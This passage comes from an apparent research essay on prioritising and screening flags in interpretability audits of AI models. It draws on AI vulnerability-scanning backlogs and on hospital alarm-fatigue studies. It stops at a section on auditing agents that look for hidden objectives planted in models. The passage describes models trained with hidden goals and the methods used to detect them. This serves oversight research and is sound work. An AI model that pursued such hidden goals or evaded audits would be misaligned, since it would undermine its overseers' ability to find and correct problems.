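With 12 hours, the auditor should examine D and then C, for an expected benefit of 68. Flag A is the most likely to be real but ranks fourth. An auditor who started with the flags most likely to be real would review A, B and D, for an expected benefit of 29.8, and would not have time for C or E. Starting with the most harmful flag, E, would take eight hours and leave time only for D and A, for an expected benefit of 27.8.

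The harm figures are guesses, but the ranking can stay the same even if they are fairly inaccurate. C stays second unless the auditor has overestimated its harm more than twofold. Long reviews can also leave a few hours unused because every remaining flag would take longer than that to review, though this hardly matters when there are hundreds of short reviews.

### Whether a longer list finds more problems

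Jiralerspong and Bricken's preference for high recall follows from the rule when missing a problem would be very harmful. Suppose finding a real problem is worth 1,000 hours of review and checking a flag takes half an hour. Then any flag with more than a 0.05% chance of being real is worth checking. In the running example, 1% of the flags are real, so the auditor should review all 10,000, even without any scores.

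That would take 5,000 hours, which is nearly three years of one person's work. The argument against putting recall first is that false flags use up limited reviewer time that would have gone to real ones. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, describes this situation in software security, where the difficulty is now assessing which potential flaws are real rather than finding them.

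To see when false flags cause misses, suppose reviewers have time for 100 of the flags in the running example. The auditor can give them any of the lists from the earlier calculations:

| List | Flags on the list | Real flags on the list | Real flags among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% FDR target | 14 or 15 | 13 | 13 |
| 50% FDR target | 89 | 45 | 45 |
| *p* < 0.05, in random order | 575 | 80 | 14 |
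| *p* < 0.05, strongest evidence first | 575 | 80 | 47 |

The list of 575 contains the most real flags, but reviewers who take it in random order reach only 14 of them, compared with 45 on the list of 89, so the extra false flags make the audit miss 31 real problems. Sorting the list of 575 by strength of evidence prevents this loss, because the reviewers run out of time before they reach the weak flags. The 10% list has only 15 flags, so most of the reviewers' time goes unused.

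If the reviewers have time for everything, they can extend the list from 89 flags to 575. At half an hour per flag, this takes another 243 hours and adds 35 real flags. That is about seven hours for each real flag, which seems like little time to spend on finding a hidden dangerous behaviour. But the gain depends on the reviewers staying alert, and hospital staff who hear too many alarms often become less alert. If reviewers recognise 90% of the real flags on the short list, they must recognise at least 51% on the long one to find as many.

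Which side is right therefore depends on facts an auditor can measure. The auditor can compare the hours available with the length of the list, use a small labelled sample to check whether the scores rank real flags above false ones, and mix known problems into lists of different lengths to see how many the reviewers catch. If there is time for the whole list and the reviewers stay accurate, the case for recall is strong. If the list is longer than anyone will read and the scores are poor, adding flags makes the audit worse.

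### Thirty-eight thousand suspected vulnerabilities

Maintainers of open-source software faced this problem on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the suspected security vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in such software. On 2 November the count was:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
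| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms reproduce each bug, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. They had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. The backlog is growing. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, the list had grown by roughly 8,000 to 9,000 candidates, but the firms had completed only a few hundred more reviews.

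The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, so false flags are not the main cause of this backlog. Even a very accurate tool can find more real problems than people can process. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they haven't yet had the capacity to report. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check.

The 94.2% is also based on a generous definition of a real finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that definition includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code. Anthropic also prioritises findings of high and critical severity, so the reviewed cases may not resemble the other 31,590.

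The experience of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, suggests that they may not. The project enrolled in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a service that sends maintainers reports without human review. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) recounts that on 5 November the project received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium severity and 44 low. Four days later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave the results for 34 published reports. Of the 25 reports the curl team had assessed, it had confirmed only six (24%) as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and rejected 19. It had not yet assessed the other nine.

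VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2%, but the two numbers measure different things. The outside firms check whether a bug is real, while the curl team checks whether it is a vulnerability. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg (2026) describes AI tools as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A flag on a model's features can fail in the same way, when the pattern is real but the behaviour is harmless.

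Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) explains that curl cannot simply discard AI-generated reports, because they are typically accurate, if wordy, and some describe real vulnerabilities that would stay open to attackers. In one week of October the project received about ten new reports a day, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, writes that sorting, fixing and dismissing them took most of the week.

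Anthropic recommends its scanner to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. This is a sensible condition for prioritizing recall, because those projects are the most likely to have time to review the false flags.

### Using a cheap test before an expensive one

Flags are now so cheap to produce that checking them can account for nearly all the cost of an audit. In the same talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, an engineer's time to review them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

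A quick screen can reduce this work. Suppose it accepts 90% of real flags (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of false ones (its specificity). Of the running example's 10,000 flags, it keeps 90 of the 100 real ones and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, or 585 in total. A second test with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first's, keeps 81 of the 90 real flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones. This leaves about 106 flags and raises precision from 15% to 77%.

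The second test also screens out nine real problems. If a full review takes two hours, the test saves about 960 hours, or roughly 106 hours for each real problem it loses. An auditor who has the time and thinks finding a real problem is worth more than 106 hours of work should skip the second test and review all 585 flags, but an auditor with only 200 hours should use it.

These figures depend on the tests making different mistakes. Two language models that judge the same feature description may well make the same ones. If a feature fires on the word "bomb" in any context, both judges will see an alarming description and accept it. In the table below, the correlation is between the two tests' verdicts on flags of the same kind, real or false:

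| Correlation | Real flags kept | False flags kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 119 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 85 or 86 | 260 | 25% |
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 undoes more than half of the gain in precision, and with perfect correlation the second test removes no further false flags. An auditor can estimate the correlation by running both tests on flags from a null control and counting how often both accept the same flag.

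The second test is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's pipeline, a misleading description could get through both the scoring and the topic filter, but a steering test doesn't depend on the description in the same way. Microsoft's MDASH, a system for finding software vulnerabilities, has a similar mix of tests. InfoQ (2026) reports that MDASH uses separate AI agents to scan code, debate and validate the findings, remove duplicates and attempt exploits. The exploit step is valuable because a working exploit is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than another model's opinion.

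*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH to turn thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. Microsoft reports that the system's recall was 96% and 100% on past vulnerabilities in two Windows components, but it may do worse on vulnerabilities nobody has found yet.

An auditor could instead accept only what two separate tools both flag. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* that AI security tools overlap very little, so this rule would discard nearly everything. Good tools can also have low agreement. Two independent tests as accurate as those in the running example would together accept 1,064 different flags but agree on only about 10% of them, because most of the flags each test accepts are false and the two tests accept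 different false flags.

Different tools can miss the same problems, just as they can raise the same false flags. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg reported that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) reports that a third tool, from the company AISLE, then found six. Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in the comparison, but the example shows that empty results from two tools can be weak evidence that no vulnerabilities remain.

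### Merging duplicates

Near-duplicate features waste review time and distort error rates. If 30 features respond to the same phrase, one review can resolve nearly all of their flags. The auditor should therefore rank groups of similar flags instead of single flags, and review one or two of the least similar flags in each group in case it contains more than one behaviour.

Even after merging, the value of examining a flag depends on what reviewers have found in related ones. Once a reviewer has confirmed a problem, examining a second flag for the same problem would avert little further harm. Similar flags also become less likely to be real when a reviewer dismisses one as an artefact. Both outcomes lower the benefit per hour of examining the related flags, so the auditor should recalculate the ranking as results come in.

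Duplicates are common in software security because many people run the same tools on the same code. They also occur within a single tool's output. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported vulnerabilities after discovering that many duplicated its own earlier findings. VulnCheck counts about 1,650 of them in Anthropic's public ledger. Merging duplicates before review would have saved maintainers from reading about the same bug twice.

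### Reserving time for rare, severe problems

Flag E, for help with weapons, ranked last among the five invented flags because its estimated probability was 0.4%. Flags like this could be passed over in every audit, even though the chance that at least one in 100 of them was real would be about one in three. Their estimates are also the least reliable, since reviewers seldom see a confirmed case. If E's true probability were 4%, its benefit per hour would be 10 and it would rank first.

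An auditor can guard against such errors by reserving some hours for severe categories, whatever their ranking. The reserve has to be small compared with the budget. In the 12-hour example, an eight-hour review of E would lower the expected benefit from 68 to 27.8 if the estimates were right. In a 400-hour audit, the same review would displace very little other work, and its result would improve the estimates for similar flags in later audits.

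curl now keeps a separate queue for severe reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October the project would handle only high and critical reports in private and ask people to submit the rest publicly, where anyone could help assess them. The team could quickly place more than 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity. That speed is essential, because a separate queue saves little time if sorting reports into it takes as long as reviewing them. An auditor can sort features quickly by their automatic labels, but this has the same weakness for bland labels as Jiralerspong and Bricken's topic filter.

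### Sampling what the screen discards

The quick screen in the running example discards 9,415 flags, ten of them real. The auditor doesn't know about the ten but can look for missed problems by reviewing a random sample of the discards. Suppose the auditor reviews 300 and finds no real problems. If a fraction *x* of the discards were real, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *x*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the discards could still contain up to about 94 real problems.

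The auditor should expect a clean sample of this size even when the screen has missed a tenth of the real problems. With ten real flags among 9,415, the chance of drawing none of them is about 72%. To rule out ten or more misses, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 2,400, four times the screen's entire output. For the roughly 19,000 features that Jiralerspong and Bricken's topic filter discarded, a clean sample of 300 would be consistent with up to about 190 misses.

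Sampling is therefore good at detecting a screen that fails badly but poor at confirming that one works well. It is more informative when the auditor focuses on the discards that matter most. If 1,000 discards concern severe subjects and a sample of 300 of them contains no real problems, the upper limit on misses in that group is below ten. This limit holds only if reviewers recognise every real problem in the sample, and it is higher if they overlook some.

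### Selecting cases with an error guarantee

Reviewed samples can also serve as labelled examples. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, use such examples to choose new cases for review while controlling the false discovery rate. Their method, conformal selection, works with any model that scores how likely each flag is to be real, provided that the auditor trained the model on separate data.

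For each new flag, the auditor calculates

*p* = (1 + number of false labelled flags with a higher score) / (1 + number of labelled flags)

and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The formula resembles the one for null runs, but the denominator counts all the labelled flags, real ones included. Multiplying *p* by the number of new flags therefore estimates how many false ones among them score at least as high as this one.

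Suppose the auditor has 999 labelled flags, 585 new ones and a 20% target. If 14 false labelled flags score above 0.9, a new flag with that score gets a p-value of 15/1,000, or 0.015. The auditor should expect about nine of the new flags that score at least 0.9 to be false. If 60 new flags score that high, the estimated false share is 15%, which is below the target, so the auditor accepts them. Now suppose a score of 0.8 has a p-value of 0.03 and 80 new flags score at least that high. The estimated false share is then 22%, so the cut-off has to be higher than 0.8.

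All the p-values use the same labelled examples, so they are not independent. Jin and Candès prove that the false discovery rate still stays at or below the target, even if the scoring model is poor. A poor model only reduces the number of real flags the auditor selects.

Jin and Candès show why a general accuracy guarantee is not enough, using a set of molecules of which 3% are active against an HIV target. A standard method, conformal prediction, gives each molecule a set of possible labels that contains the true one 90% of the time. When they selected the molecules whose set contained only "active", about 80% of the selections were false, because the 90% was an average over all the molecules, most of which they had not selected. Even with a 99% guarantee, more than 35% of the selections were false. Conformal selection kept the false discovery rate close to its target.

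*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) extends the idea to prediction sets that remain valid for the selected cases. An auditor could use it to give each shortlisted flag a range of likely severity, which would help estimate *B*.

Auditors who prioritize recall can also use conformal selection to limit errors among the flags they discard. To do this, they reverse the labels and control the share of real problems among the discards. They need to choose the target carefully when real flags are rare. In the running example, only 1% of the flags are real, so discarding everything could meet a 1% target. A target of 0.1% would allow about nine missed problems among 9,415 discards, and meeting it would require more than 1,000 labelled flags.

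The guarantee requires the labelled and new flags to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Labelled flags from an audit of an older model may not meet this condition, because the new model has different features and perhaps different problems. The highest-ranked flags from the current audit don't meet it either. Anthropic's 6,376 reviewed vulnerabilities are a large labelled set, but if its reviewers favoured severe cases, the guarantee would not cover the remaining candidates.

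Jin and Candès point out that random sampling from a fixed collection satisfies the condition. In the running example, the auditor could label a random 200 of the 585 flags that pass the first screen and use those labels to select among the other 385. With a 20% target, the procedure could then accept a group as small as ten flags. The auditor would also find about 31 of the real problems while labeling the 200.

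## What hospital alarms show about overloaded reviewers

Reviewers find more problems with a longer list of flags only if they stay alert. Hospitals have a similar difficulty, because bedside monitors sound far more alarms than staff need to act on. A monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement such as blood pressure or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, or when a program detects an abnormal heart rhythm. After hearing many alarms that needed no action, staff can become slower to respond to new ones or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue.

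### A month of alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm recorded in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units treated 461 patients, whose monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 1.15 million concerned heart rhythm, 610,000 concerned vital signs outside their limits, and 790,000 concerned technical problems such as a loose sensor. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

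Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal rhythm. They looked at all seven of the available heart traces and, where necessary, at blood pressure, blood oxygen and medical records. When pairs of them judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false:

| Alarm | What it should mean | Alarms judged | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic rhythm with no normal beats | 158 | 32.3% |
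| Asystole | No heartbeat for five or six seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more abnormal beats in a row, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more abnormal beats in a row, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more abnormal beats in a row, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |

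The false alarm rate varied widely by alarm type. Two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal without treatment, were true. Staff who applied the average false alarm rate of 89% to every alarm would badly underestimate how often these were true.

One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeats showed clearly on one of the seven traces but were small on the other six, so the monitor often failed to count them and sounded alarms for a slowed or stopped heart. Even without this patient, at least 79% of the alarms were false. The case resembles a dictionary with 30 features for the same phrase, in that one cause can account for much of the list.

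The same weakness in the program affected other patients. Heartbeats were visible on at least one trace in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. Movement also caused false alarms. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a dangerous rhythm. Only 9% of the false alarms had a poor signal, so better electrodes would not have prevented most of them.

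Unsuitable settings added many more alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the rate. Only a third of the patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on.

### Why published rates differ

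Drew and colleagues' data can give very different figures depending on whether one counts true alarms or actionable ones. Of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 (13%) were true. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode, accounted for 334 of these. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) therefore lists only 0.3% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms as actionable.

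For this reason, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) uses the terms "valid" and "actionable" instead of "true" and "false". An alarm is valid if it correctly identifies the patient's condition. A valid alarm is also actionable if it leads to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In the children's hospital studied, 75.6% of intensive care alarms were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. Among heart rate alarms in intensive care, 95.4% were valid and 1.0% were actionable.

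Validity corresponds to the auditor's question of whether a flag comes from chance or an artefact, and actionability to the question of whether it shows anything concerning. Even if almost none of a tool's flags come from chance or artefacts, almost all of them could still be false in the sense that they show nothing concerning.

In the studies Paine and colleagues reviewed, the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from less than 1% to 36%. The studies covered different wards and types of alarm, and often relied on one person's judgement. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which 85–99% needed no intervention. Both figures can be right, because a valid alarm may need no intervention.

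A 2020 amendment to the international standard for medical alarms offers a common definition of an actionable alarm, which Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. An alarm is actionable if staff would be expected to intervene within a certain time, which depends on the alarm's priority, to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. Klopfenstein and colleagues say that less than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, and that many research projects still record only whether an alarm was technically true.

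Klopfenstein and colleagues propose labelling alarms automatically from hospital records. Their rules mark an alarm as actionable if staff increased breathing support or changed medication soon afterwards. This is much faster than watching videos, but it measures what staff did, which may differ from what they should have done. If nobody answered a real emergency, the rules could label the alarm nonactionable. An auditor who trains a triage model on past reviewers' decisions runs the same risk, because every real problem the reviewers dismissed becomes a training example of a false flag.

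### Whether false alarms slow the response

In 2010, the press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had repeatedly sounded alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. A single case can't show how often this happens, so Bonafide and colleagues tried to measure it.

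They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. In 210 hours, they observed 5,070 alarms. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They then compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. This left 647 alarms for the main analysis:

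| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In a statistical model of these data, response time rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. The middle and highest groups did not differ significantly, and the highest group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median was shortest in the highest group, so the slowdown there comes from alarms that went unanswered for a very long time.

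The study shows an association, but other differences between patients could explain it. A child whose monitor alarms constantly may also be sicker or have a busier nurse, and the sample was too small to adjust for this. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four said they had responded faster as a result.

The nurses may also have been reasoning well when they waited, since a monitor that has sounded 80 times for no good reason is likely to do so again. The explanation affects which remedy would work for reviewers. Breaks and shorter shifts could help tired reviewers, but they wouldn't change the mind of a reviewer who has correctly concluded that most flags are worthless.

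A larger study by Bonafide's group weakens the case for an effect of recent exposure. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), it covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 (0.4%) were actionable. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Several other factors did:

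| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Other alarms | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | Earlier alarms had not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

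The nurses seem to have judged how likely each alarm was to matter. Slow responses harmed none of the 100 children, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses had predicted well which alarms would be important. But with only 100 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%.

Other evidence suggests that the total number of alarms has a modest effect on response time. Paine and colleagues found only two studies that related alarm exposure to response time, one of them the 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses' response time was 57.6 seconds for the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms in particular made no detectable difference.

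*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms after 132 seconds. The busier hospitals averaged about 120 alarms an hour. By the study's estimates, doubling that would add about one second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. So staff under pressure mostly delayed confirming the less important alarms, as a good triage system would have them do. But confirming an alarm on a monitor doesn't necessarily mean checking the patient.

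### Unreliable alarms and rare targets

Laboratory experiments can vary the share of false alarms directly. Bonafide and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or respond to them more slowly. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, cite a related finding that nurses' response rate roughly matches how reliable they think the alarms are, so nurses who believe that 10% of alarms are true respond to about 10%.

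In an audit, this habit would miss many real flags if reviewers chose flags at random. In the running example, a reviewer with the list of 575 flags, 14% of them real, would examine 14% of the list and reach about 11 of its 80 real flags. With the list of 89 flags, 51% of them real, the same reviewer would reach about 23 of the 45 real flags. Reviewers who could recognise which flags were more likely to be real would do better, as nurses do with lethal heart rhythms. When a real problem is serious enough, the expected-benefit rule supports reviewing every flag despite low precision.

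People can also look at a rare target and fail to recognise it. Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005 in visual searches for a target among other items. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that when targets are rare, people require stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. They therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets.

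Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the scans they read. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of the cancers at the low cancer rate of ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when a much larger share of the scans showed cancer.

If auditors behave similarly, a quick screen could improve their accuracy as well as save time. A reviewer who checked all 10,000 flags and missed 30% of the 100 real ones would find 70. The screen in the running example loses ten real flags but raises the share of flags that are real from 1% to 15%. If the reviewer then missed only 12%, they would find 79 of the remaining 90. The benefit might be smaller, since 15% is still fairly low.

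The rarest targets are the hardest to detect. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security and finds that players were very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared. Mammography also has very rare targets, including one specific sign of cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. An auditor may never have seen a confirmed example of the most dangerous behaviours, so these could be the hardest to recognise.

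The effect may be smaller in an audit, because some laboratory misses are hasty responses that people correct when they get the chance, and an auditor usually has time for a second look. Auditors could also make the opposite error and flag harmless behavior. Cox examines the role of feedback and compares the low-prevalence effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people start to count borderline cases as examples when clear ones become rare. An auditor who has seen no real deception for weeks might start to classify ordinary politeness as deception.

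### What hospitals have tried

Reducing the number of alarms is easy, since switching off the monitors would do it. The hard part is doing so without missing real emergencies, and only five of the eight intervention studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed measured safety. The evidence for the main remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Effect on alarms | Missed events or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wider limits: oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer in a randomised trial | More real cases of low oxygen (6% instead of 2%) |
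| Limits adjusted for each patient | No reduction in one month of hospital data | Not measured |
| 15-second delay | Similar to the 85% limit, in a retrospective calculation | Later detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen, also calculated |
| Removing repeated alarms for a known condition | Proposed but not tested | Not measured |
| Algorithm that checks every heart trace | Proposed but not tested | Not measured |
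| Disposable electrode wires | 29% fewer signal-failure alarms in a randomised trial | No adverse outcomes |

The oxygen trial suggests that some alarms that seem unnecessary still protect patients. A patient whose alarm sounds at 90% often needs no treatment, but the alarm presumably prompted staff to check some patients before their oxygen fell further. Other hospitals widened limits with better results, but they made several changes at once, so nobody can tell which were responsible. On one children's ward, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day, and staff missed no acute deterioration.

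Adjusting alarm limits for individual patients works only if staff make large enough changes in time. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) analysed heart rate alarms from the same month and hospital as Drew and colleagues. Staff had adjusted the limits for only 51% of the patients with these alarms, after a median of 17.9 hours. They typically raised the upper limit by five beats a minute and reduced the lower limit by one. In one case, they reduced the lower limit from 50 to 48, and the monitor sounded 41 more alarms in the next 2.6 hours.

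*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested adjusted alarm settings in a simulated ward. Thirty nurses and assistants faced either 18 alarms under default settings or 11 under settings adjusted to the patient's condition. The share of alarms they addressed rose from 68.9% to 86.7% with the adjusted settings, and the share of addressed alarms they handled incorrectly fell from 9.5% to 2.6%.

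The rise in the share of alarms answered doesn't show that participants with fewer alarms answered more of the actionable ones. Both versions contained the same eight actionable alarms, and the seven that the researchers removed were all nonactionable. If participants answered all eight actionable alarms in both versions and about half of the others, the overall share would rise by almost as much as it did. The fall in errors is better evidence of a benefit.

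Briefly delaying alarms before they sound removes those that resolve on their own. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which delays reduced false alarms by 25–67%. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. That indicates how many alarms a delay might remove, but not whether removing them is safe. In Drew and colleagues' data, a ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia that no implanted device had ended. A 30-second delay would have kept the alarms for all 12 life-threatening episodes but given staff 30 seconds less to respond to each cardiac arrest.

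To reduce repeated alarms, Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors sound an alarm for atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops. This would have silenced nearly all of the 15,296 rhythm alarms from the patient with persistent atrial fibrillation. They also recommend that algorithms use every available trace to detect heartbeats. Both ideas are sensible, but somebody would need to check how many real emergencies the new rules suppressed.

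Fernandes and colleagues are more cautious. They show every alarm, labelled with the estimated probability that it is false. The estimate uses data such as battery level, electrode changes and the patient's movements. They tested the system only in a simulation with four patients, so its effect on nurses is unknown. The label could help nurses prioritise, but it could also lead them to ignore a real emergency.

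Training has had a smaller effect. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

The recent studies do not show whether any of these remedies cures alarm fatigue. The Swedish and Kenyan studies observed existing alarms without testing a remedy. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that researchers have a validated questionnaire for alarm fatigue but have not yet used it in an intervention study. They say it is unknown whether fewer nonactionable alarms would reduce the fatigue.

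### How far the comparison goes

In Bonafide's larger study, 0.4% of alarms were actionable, similar to the 1% of flags in the running example. But a nurse receives alarms one at a time while caring for patients, and a delay of minutes can be fatal. An auditor receives flags in a batch, can sort them before starting, and usually loses little by reading one a day later. We can therefore learn little about audits from the response times in the nursing studies. Reading mammograms is a closer comparison because an auditor's accuracy also depends on recognising a real problem when it comes up.

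Nurses also get feedback much faster than auditors do. A nurse who enters the room can usually see whether the patient needs help, and if the nurse doesn't go and the patient gets worse, the monitor will probably sound again. An auditor who dismisses a real flag may never learn of the mistake. Without feedback, auditors may be slower to conclude that flags are unreliable, which would protect them from one cause of alarm fatigue. But an auditor who reached that conclusion too early, after a few false alarms, might never discover that it was wrong.

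The lessons about tools and measurement apply to audits because they don't depend on auditors behaving like nurses. An auditor should report separately how many flags are valid and how many call for action, since one number can't describe both. It also makes sense to correct an artefact in the tool before asking people to work around it. The oxygen trial is another reason to sample the flags that a filter discards. Retesting a flag on new prompts is also safer than waiting to see whether an alarm persists, because waiting delays a patient's care and retesting only uses computation.

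Predictions about how human interpretability auditors would perform are conjecture. No published experiment seems to have tested whether they become less accurate as the share of false flags rises, or whether they would miss rare behaviours as often as radiologists miss rare cancers. Noisy tools can also mislead AI agents, but an agent's errors would be poor evidence about human attention.

Researchers could test whether auditors recognize fewer problems in long lists by hiding known problems in short and long lists and assigning auditors to the lists at random. They would need about 62 hidden problems for each type of list to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recognition from 90% to 70%, and more if each auditor reviewed several of the hidden problems.

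Developers could also hide known problems in routine audits and tell the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. In visual search experiments, this kind of feedback reduced misses, but mainly for targets like the ones the researchers had inserted. Reviewers who practise on hidden cases of flattery may therefore get better at spotting flattery but not sabotage.

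## How noisy tools affect AI investigators

AI models now do much of the sorting. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison, Claude described the features, scored the descriptions and chose which topics to flag. An investigator agent, which is an AI model with tools and instructions to find out what is wrong with another model, also decides for itself which leads to follow.

Agents are easier to study than people because researchers can start an agent from the same point hundreds of times, while a person who has learned the answer can't repeat an audit. If researchers plant a behaviour in the target model, they can also count how often the agent finds it. Each run starts afresh, so nothing like alarm fatigue carries over from one to the next, but a noisy tool can still mislead the agent within a run.

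In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and three of four human research teams found it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent given the same task succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

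### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

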